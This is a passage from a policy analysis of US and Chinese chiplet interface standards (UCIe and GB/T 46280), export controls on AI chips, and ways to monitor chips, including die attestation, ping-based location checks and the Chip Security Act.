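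On 19 November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) closed off part of this route by reducing the ways to overcome the presumption for designers in places where advanced AI chips need a licence. The change depends on where the designer is located or where its ultimate parent has its headquarters, according to Morrison Foerster, so a Chinese company cannot avoid it simply by opening a design office abroad. Designers elsewhere can still seek approval, and in April the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) extended their deadline for applying to 31 December.

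Chipmakers reacted to the tighter US controls within days. *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that TSMC is halting some work at 16 nanometres and below until customers obtain US licences, which leaves Chinese designers mostly with its 28- and 40-nanometre processes and without high-bandwidth memory or advanced packaging. *美 수출통제 강화에 삼성·TSMC, 중국행 첨단 칩 일부 출하 중단* (박, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that Samsung also paused some shipments, and names Baidu's chip unit Kunlun and ByteDance as Samsung's Chinese customers. The volume of paused shipments is unknown, and not all supplies to the two companies stopped. Some phone chips are affected too, because designers can no longer avoid the licence requirement just by showing that a chip is not for AI.

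ByteDance's UCIe membership did not exempt it from the rule. Biren, which helped write the Chinese tests for UCIe links, is in an even weaker position. Foundries have needed a licence to send Biren chips since BIS added it to the Entity List in October 2023, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* explains. Even if Biren designed a perfect UCIe link, it would still have to find a factory willing and able to make it.

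### A chiplet that translates between standards

A company that wanted to put an already manufactured UCIe die and an already manufactured GB/T 46280 die in one package could place a small third die between them, with a UCIe interface on one side and a GB/T 46280 interface on the other. This die would receive a block of data, check it, unpack it, regroup the bits for the other link and send them on with a new checksum.

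The cost can be estimated for a link that carries 4 terabytes per second, counting both directions. The edge density and energy of the UCIe side are the consortium's figures for UCIe 2.0. Everything else is assumed:

- GB/T 46280 matches UCIe in density and energy.
- The translating die is 4 millimetres deep, enough for two interfaces and the logic between them.
- Conversion uses 0.1 picojoules per bit and takes 6 nanoseconds.
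- Each link takes 4 nanoseconds to cross.

| | 2.5D, direct | 2.5D, translated | 2D, direct | 2D, translated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area of extra die | None | 12 mm² | None | 72 mm² |
| Energy per bit | 0.25 pJ | 0.6 pJ | 0.5 pJ | 1.1 pJ |
| Power at 4 TB/s | 8 W | 19 W | 16 W | 35 W |
| Delay, one way | 4 ns | 14 ns | 4 ns | 14 ns |

The area depends on how much edge each link needs, which is about 3 millimetres in a 2.5D package and 18 in a 2D one. The energy roughly doubles because every bit now crosses two links. In a package that draws 1,000 watts, the translating die would add 1 to 2 percent to the power draw.

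The delay affects checks between processor cores more than an accelerator's memory reads. A request and its reply each take an extra 10 nanoseconds, or 20 in total. If an accelerator normally waits 500 nanoseconds for data from memory, the wait grows by 4 percent, and the chip can hide the increase by requesting the data earlier. To keep 2 terabytes per second flowing in one direction during those 20 nanoseconds, it needs room for another 40 kilobytes of data in transit, which is very little. But if two processor cores normally take 80 nanoseconds to check each other's cached data, each check takes 25 percent longer.

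The silicon is the smallest part of the cost of adding the die. If a wafer costs $5,000 and yields 5,000 good dies, each 12-square-millimetre die costs $1. If adding the die ruins one package in a hundred, and the other contents of a package are worth $5,000, the expected loss is $50 per package. Designing the die might cost $50 million, or $500 per package over 100,000 packages. The total is then about $551 per package, just under 3 percent of the price of a $20,000 accelerator. Over 10,000 packages, the design cost alone is $5,000 per package, a quarter of the accelerator's price.

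A large company could therefore afford to work around the incompatibility, while a start-up probably could not unless a supplier sold the same translating die to many customers. Hao Qinfen's IEEE project, which aims to bridge the physical layers of existing standards, could make such a die easier to design.

The estimate is favourable to translation in some ways. It assumes that both dies carry AXI. If the UCIe die used CXL to keep cached data consistent, the translating die would have to reproduce that behaviour over a link whose standard has no chapter on CXL. In a 2.5D package, the silicon under the dies would also need to be larger, and the two dies would still need compatible power and cooling.

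For a new product, though, the company would probably skip the third die, since it could put a UCIe interface on its own die and keep the rest of the design. Translation is mainly a way to use existing dies, and its cost sets a rough upper limit on how much trouble incompatibility can cause.

A translating die cannot replace a licence or a factory. If BIS refuses to let a listed firm have an American die, the firm has no use for one. A translating die made abroad at 16 nanometres or below would fall under the presumption on logic chips. Its Chinese designer could avoid that by moving to a 28-nanometre process, but if the slower circuits ran at half speed, the die would need twice as much edge for the same bandwidth.

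### What the United States could lose

The opposite argument assumes that controls work only on things other people need. In *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman explained how a state at the centre of a network can cut off its rivals, as the United States has done with the dollar payment system. They also recognised that rivals have a reason to find ways around the centre. If Chinese chip designers stop relying on UCIe and its American suppliers, the United States will have less to withhold from them later.

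One version of this concern is that American companies would lose influence over the specification. Companies such as Intel, AMD and Nvidia help decide what UCIe will support next, and they hear what Chinese members want from it. They would have no comparable place in the HiPi Alliance. BIS regards competing national standards as harmful to US interests. But influence over UCIe has not been used for export control so far, since the consortium's terms do not exclude listed firms. American companies would lose early knowledge of what Chinese firms want and perhaps some patent royalties, which are mainly commercial losses. The main exception would be any feature for identifying or authenticating dies, since that could be used for monitoring.

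The second concern is that a separate standard would give Chinese suppliers a protected market. They already have much of the listed firms' business without a national standard, because those firms have difficulty buying American circuit designs. The new customers would be Alibaba, ByteDance and other unlisted companies, which can still choose Synopsys or Cadence. If state-owned buyers required GB/T 46280, these companies would have a reason to switch. Their orders would pay for better Chinese circuits, which the suppliers could then also sell to listed firms.

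Separate standards would reduce US leverage somewhat, but over interface circuits, which are among the less important parts of an AI chip. Withholding a component sets a firm back by, at most, the difference between that component and the best substitute it can get. A protected market reduces that difference by improving the substitute. For interface circuits, the difference is probably modest already, since VeriSilicon and others sell UCIe designs. It is larger for design software, and larger still for advanced manufacturing and high-bandwidth memory. A national interface standard does little to help Chinese companies catch up in any of these three areas.

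The argument has become more prominent because the US government now treats the spread of American technology as a goal in itself. *America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, calls for exporting the "full AI technology stack" to allies and partners, and counts standards as part of it, along with hardware, models, software and applications. Supporters of this approach want other countries to build on American technology before they come to depend on China's.

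Chiplet interfaces suit this aim less well than software or networking, because a data centre operator in Brazil buys finished accelerators and has no reason to care how the dies inside them communicate. A more immediate obstacle for American suppliers there is the November 2026 rule, which requires licences for advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. The rule exempts chips for companies based in the United States, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered there, if the exporter meets reporting requirements.

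If American and Chinese suppliers both used UCIe, a designer in a country such as India who was assembling a product from ready-made dies could replace an American die with a cheaper Chinese one. Separate standards would make that replacement harder, which would protect whichever side made the first sale. An American government trying to win such customers might therefore welcome a split where American suppliers were ahead and regret it where Chinese suppliers undercut them. The effect is small for now because few companies buy dies this way.

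The timing of the two effects favours keeping a shared standard. Separate standards would deny restricted firms little today, because licences and factory rules already stop the most important transactions. They would help Chinese suppliers only a little at first, but that help could grow over several generations of chips. This is a judgement about likely incentives, and nobody has yet measured either effect.

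### China's draft controls on chip design

China may also restrict what its own engineers contribute abroad. On 16 October 2026, its ministries of commerce and of science and technology proposed adding 40 technologies to the catalogue of those that Chinese companies cannot export or need a licence to export. Design technology for 2.5D and 3D AI chips would require a licence, according to *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), a report in the state-run Global Times. The ministries took comments until 15 November.

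The draft covers know-how for assembling AI dies, though its published summaries do not name die-to-die standards. *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026) lists criteria that include manufacturing at 14 nanometres or below, floating-point arithmetic, advanced packaging and bonding. 荣 considers this a low threshold that would cover the design files of Cambricon, ChangXin and Huawei's HiSilicon. The proposals also cover high-speed interconnects for clusters of at least 10,000 accelerators, but those connect machines rather than dies.

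The ministries propose lighter treatment for standards work. In *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026), published by the financial news site 华尔街见闻, a ministry spokesperson promises automatic licences for companies that export AI technology to take part in writing international standards. The rules would not cover technology already in the public domain or products made with the listed technology. A Chinese supplier could therefore sell a finished translating die abroad, but might need a licence to transfer the design of a 2.5D product to a foreign partner.

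The two governments would treat similar conversations differently. When an American engineer shares eligible technology in a UCIe working group, the release is outside the EAR and the company has nothing to report. If a Chinese engineer shared restricted packaging know-how in the same meeting, the employer would still be exporting it and would have to apply for a licence, even if approval was a formality. Beijing would have a record of what its companies contributed, and could later slow approvals without writing a new rule.

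Companies already have to register before certain exports of the listed technologies, mainly transfers of ownership, licences for use abroad and changes that give a foreign party control. An ordinary technical proposal to a consortium does not obviously fit any of these. But a cautious legal department might stop its engineers from contributing until the ministries explain the exemption, much as some American companies did after 2019. If that happened, Chinese contributions to UCIe would fall, and companies would find it easier to propose anything new about packaging to a domestic alliance.

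The ministries also promise automatic licences for Chinese companies that send designs abroad for manufacture. Beijing evidently still wants its designers to use foreign factories, and the obstacle is now the American rule of November 2026.

### Private links

Many of the largest AI chips, including Nvidia's Blackwell, use a private link, and Huawei can do the same in its Ascend 910C. Both sides of the argument nonetheless assume that important AI chips will use a public interface.

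Separate public standards would make almost no difference to export controls for these products. Huawei could not attach a bare Blackwell die to an Ascend die today, and it would be no closer if every company in China joined UCIe. A national standard also would not give Chinese suppliers Huawei's interface business unless Huawei decided to buy from them.

A public standard is more useful to companies that cannot afford to design every die themselves, and to large companies that want to buy a supporting die, such as one for networking or memory control. Nvidia has moved some way in this direction by opening NVLink to selected partners, but it controls the terms. A company that licenses its link this way can also refuse customers, and the UCIe consortium has shown little sign of wanting to do that. If outsiders' dies become important in AI accelerators, the owner of a private link may have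 more power to exclude a Chinese firm than any public standard would give the US government.

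## What separate standards would do to monitoring

Monitoring AI hardware can mean finding out what Chinese companies are designing, checking which dies are inside a package, or checking where a chip is and what it computes. Separate die-to-die standards would affect each differently.

### What outsiders learn from standards work

American companies would no longer learn early what Chinese members want from UCIe if those members moved their work to the HiPi Alliance. If several Chinese members asked for more bandwidth from widely spaced bumps, for instance, American companies hearing the request could infer that those members expected to rely on ordinary packaging for some time. They could not tell from the finished specification who had asked or why.

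The meetings give only a narrow view of Chinese plans, though. Huawei, Cambricon and Biren do not appear on UCIe's member lists under their own names, so attendees learn little directly about some of the companies that most concern BIS. A company's requests about an interface also don't show how many chips it can make. And the people who hear those requests work for chip companies, not for the government. If they passed their notes to BIS and word got out, Chinese engineers would soon stop explaining anything useful.

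Chinese standards documents make up for part of the loss. For example, the Chinese tests for UCIe links revealed that two listed firms, Biren and Hygon, were preparing for that interface. UCIe's member lists did not show this. GB/T 46280 might also reveal some of Huawei's plans, since HiSilicon took part in its launch, whereas a private link leaves no public document. But published standards omit rejected proposals, and Beijing can withhold details, as it did with WAPI's cipher until 2006.

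Analysts have better sources than standards meetings for the most important questions. TechInsights found TSMC's die in a Huawei accelerator by examining the product, and no standards meeting would have revealed it. The US government would therefore probably lose very little information from separate standards.

### How UCIe manages the dies in a package

Once a manufacturer seals several dies in a package, engineers cannot attach instruments to the wires between them, and some dies have no direct connection to the package's outer pins. UCIe 2.0 therefore added a management network that runs through all the dies. In a white paper on that version, Das Sharma describes functions for discovering dies, configuring them, reporting errors and collecting telemetry (measurements a device sends out as it runs).

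Suppose a package contains two processor dies and a networking die. When it powers up, a controller called the management director finds the dies and works out how they are connected. Each die gets a chiplet ID. Mannan (2026) explains in *UCIe Manageability*, a post on Cadence's website, that every management unit's address combines the chiplet ID of its die with the unit's own ID within that die. A message from one processor die can therefore cross the other to reach the networking die.

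The director then configures the dies by reading and writing their registers. For example, it can load firmware or set how a die manages its power and temperature. Because the messages follow a common protocol, the same basic software works with dies from different vendors.

Each die also has a hub that gives access to the die's test, debugging and telemetry circuits, which UCIe calls "spokes". One spoke in the networking die might test its memory, and another might record its temperature. Management software queries the hub to find out which spokes the die has. Each spoke has a vendor ID that the consortium assigns and a device ID that the vendor chooses. The software uses both IDs to determine which driver to load. The hub then passes requests to the right spoke.

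Results can leave the package through a bridge to PCIe or to SMBus, a slow connection that computers use for system management. Management messages between dies can share the main link or use a separate one. The simplest separate link needs four bumps and carries 800 megabits per second in each direction, which is plenty for temperatures and error counts. An eight-lane version carries 256 gigabits per second.

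All of this is optional in UCIe 2.0, so a company can follow the standard and leave it out. Das Sharma notes in a presentation that the only security version 2.0 defines is access control, which determines who may read or change a register. Access control does not verify that the value in the register is true, so a die could report a false identity without breaking any access rule.

### Trusted reports in UCIe 4.0

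UCIe 4.0, the version from November 2026, lets a package check some of what its dies report. The announcement on TechPowerUp describes Trusted Reporting of Chiplet State, a function that helps detect spoofed or manipulated information. According to the summary of a change notice on the UCIe Consortium's *Specifications* page, a die has a standard lifecycle state, such as manufacturing, field operation or failure analysis. The state matters because engineers need test and debugging access in the factory that an attacker could exploit in a finished product.

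Each die has a protected module, the Chiplet Trust Agent, which derives secret keys jointly with a Security Director elsewhere in the package. The keys are symmetric, meaning that both sides hold the same secret. In a typical check of this kind, the director sends the die a new random number *N*. The die combines *N*, its state *S* and the key *K* to produce a short tag:

*t* = HMAC(*K*, *N* ‖ *S*)

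HMAC is a standard function whose output nobody can feasibly predict without the key. The two bars mean that the die joins *N* and *S*. The director calculates the tag for the expected state and compares it with the die's tag. If they match, the answer came from something that holds the key, and the new random number shows that it is not a recording of an old answer. The director can check a die's state at start-up and again while the package is running.

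UCIe 4.0 also protects management messages in both directions. If a faulty or malicious die changed an error count from 900 to 0 while relaying a message, the receiver could detect the change.

The network may also come to cover more of the package. Peddie (2026) explains in *UCIe 4.0 brings memory into chiplets* that logic dies connected to version 4.0's new memory link can manage HBM. These dies could presumably report on that memory too.

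GB/T 46280 appears to define no common way to list every die, read its telemetry and authenticate the responses. None of its five parts is about management or security, though a die must keep track of some information about its own link. The full text may include smaller management features that the public previews don't show, and companies can add private ones. The HiPi Alliance also plans testing standards, which might eventually provide some of these functions.

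### What the reports cannot prove

An outside inspector could learn less from these functions than their names suggest, because the consortium designed them to help companies test, run and repair packages. An inspector who reads that a die is in field operation with its debugging access closed still can't tell whether it is training a model. A vendor could add a spoke that counted arithmetic operations, but the owner would have to let somebody read the count.

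Keys are a harder problem because anyone who can check a tag made with a symmetric key can also forge one. This hardly matters inside a package, where the assembler only wants to catch a counterfeit or faulty die. It matters a great deal between governments, because a Chinese company that held *K* could forge any report, and an American inspector who held it could fabricate a violation.

Outsiders would need a digital signature instead, which a device makes with a private key and anyone can check with a public one. The Security Director could in principle check the dies with symmetric keys and then sign a summary for the inspector. But the inspector would have to trust whoever put the private key in the Security Director.

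Some dies may not report at all. UCIe 4.0 is backward compatible, so a package can presumably combine new dies with older ones that lack trusted reporting. A die on a private link might also not appear on the network.

Inspectors can also find out what packages contain by X-raying or opening a sample of them. If 1 percent of the 10,000 accelerators in a data centre contained an undeclared die, a random sample of 300 would have about a 95 percent chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of including at least one of them. Destroying all 300 by opening them would cost $6 million at $20,000 each, or 3 percent of the value of all 10,000, but X-rays might spare most of them. Sampling works with any interface, though it shows only what hardware is present, not what it does.

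### Checking where chips are

US monitoring policy focuses on location because smugglers have moved so many chips. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025.

CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (2026) compares several ways to check a chip's location and favours one based on "pings", with physical inspections to follow up suspicious results. A server at a known location sends the chip a random number. The chip signs it with a secret key and returns it, and the server times the exchange. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip over fibre takes no more than 4 milliseconds, the chip is at most about 400 kilometres away.

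A smuggler can make a chip seem further away by delaying its reply, but cannot make it seem closer. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a signal over fibre would take at least 26 milliseconds to travel from a landmark in Singapore to a chip in Shenzhen and back. That delay would prevent a smuggler from making the chip appear to be in a Singapore data centre. The check fails if someone extracts the chip's key and installs it in a computer near the landmark. If the owner keeps the chip offline, the check shows only that the chip has stopped answering.

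CSET recommends that a third party certified by BIS run the servers, and that a single organisation keep track of where each chip should be, even after several resales. It expects the system to produce leads and make smuggling more expensive, and to do so at a feasible cost. But it warns that location checks have significant shortcomings, which it thinks have received too little attention.

None of this depends on a die-to-die standard. Only one die in the package needs to hold the key and answer the server.

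### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon require location checks. Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on 26 March 2026, by 42 votes to 0 according to the copy of the bill's record in wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act*. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports that the bill had gained urgency a week earlier, when prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers.

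The committee's version would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for covered chips that companies export. Pings are only one option. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), an earlier text, also accepts periodic on-site audits, or periodic certifications by a US-headquartered company that keeps secure control of the chips. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that "periodic" audits need not be random, so owners could move chips before the auditors arrived. Rehman disclaims any legal expertise, but the objection is sound, though the Commerce Department could meet it by requiring audits at short notice.

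The chip industry has given mixed signals about whether tracking would work. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately assured him it could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia has not confirmed his account.

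As of 5 December 2026, the Chip Security Act was not yet law. Its supporters want to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress reliably passes. The full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee have each approved a version of that bill (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, 2026). In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office, named the act as one of three chip bills likely to join the Senate's version.

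Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott backed the chip measures on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that his was the last approval the sponsors needed and that congressional leaders might release the final text within days.

The act is about where chips are, and checking what they compute is harder. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that AI chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model weights held in their memory. An inspector could later compare the snapshots with the developer's record of how it trained the model. The US government has no such system. Its November 2026 rule on data centres depends largely on what exporters know about their customers.

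### China's questions to Nvidia

China has already objected to the idea of tracking. On 31 July 2025, its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market to comply with US export limits. The regulator cited calls in Congress for tracking functions on exported chips but published no evidence that the H20 had any. Nvidia denied the allegation and published a statement titled "No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware."

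American supporters of the act argue that it requires none of those things. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* quotes a clause that rules out reading the bill as requiring a kill switch or geofencing, which would disable a chip outside an approved area. The clause should ease the fear that this law would let Washington turn chips off. It is less reassuring to a Chinese data centre operator whose chips would hold secret keys and answer a server approved by the US government, because the operator could not easily confirm that the chips sent nothing else.

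### Monitoring by the United States alone

Separate die-to-die standards would barely affect American monitoring of American chips. Congress can require Nvidia to add a location check whatever interface its dies use, and Blackwell already uses a private link. Even if every Chinese chip inside China used UCIe 4.0, the owners would have no reason to let American officials read the chips' reports.

A shared standard would be most useful if an American agency obtained a Chinese accelerator. If the accelerator's dies used UCIe and its makers had included the management functions and left them accessible, the agency might be able to list the dies and read their vendor IDs with ordinary UCIe tools, without opening the package. For an accelerator built to GB/T 46280, the agency would need Chinese tools or its own tools written from the published standard. It could also open the package, as TechInsights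 does. A shared standard would therefore save some work, provided the dies reported accurate information.

The best argument for separate standards is that American companies could build stronger identification into UCIe without needing Chinese members to agree. After the dispute over the H20, those members might oppose anything that resembles tracking, and Alibaba may still have a seat on the board. But the US government can order American companies to provide tracking without waiting for a consortium. Keeping Chinese engineers out of the meetings where UCIe designs its security would also add little protection, because a sound security scheme only needs its keys to be secret.

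### Monitoring that both sides accept

Mauricio Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, identify six largely independent ways the United States and China could verify an agreement to limit large training runs, if each let the other check its data centres. One relies on security features built into AI chips, two on separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three on people, such as whistleblowers. They caution that nobody has yet built or stress-tested many of these technologies.

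A die-to-die standard matters to monitoring mainly through the features inside chips. If both countries used UCIe, their engineers could examine the same security design, agree how to test it and recognise a suspicious report. If the agreement required a small monitoring die in every package to record how much data the processor dies exchanged, a joint team could design one version for both countries' chips. With separate standards, the team would need two versions, and each country's inspectors would know one much better than the other. This is the best argument for a shared standard. The loss of shared knowledge matters more than the cost of a second design, which the two countries could spread over a great many accelerators.

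The argument for separate standards is about trust. Chinese officials who suspected that the H20 had a backdoor would be unlikely to rely on a security module defined by an American consortium, and American officials would probably feel the same about a Chinese one. A flaw in a common module could also let one government falsify reports from both countries' chips. Two independent designs would be less likely to have the same flaw.

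With separate standards, each country could keep control of its own chip packages and accept jointly built monitoring devices outside them. Those devices could attach to connections that both countries already use, such as PCIe and Ethernet. The New START nuclear arms treaty is a partial precedent. It let the United States and Russia inspect each other's deployed warheads without requiring them to build missiles to a common design.

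On balance, a shared standard is slightly better for mutual verification because it leaves the two countries more options. With the same interface, they can still have separate security modules and keys, or put all their monitoring outside the package. With different interfaces, a common module is harder to build and inspect. This advantage exists only if the two governments want to verify something together.

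Unilateral tracking could also make mutual monitoring less likely. A ping-based location check would work in both directions if each country ran landmark servers near the other's data centres, but Beijing may be slow to accept a technique it first encountered as an American export control. Whether there is one die-to-die standard or two, negotiators would have to settle who makes the keys, who runs the servers and how quickly inspectors can enter a building.
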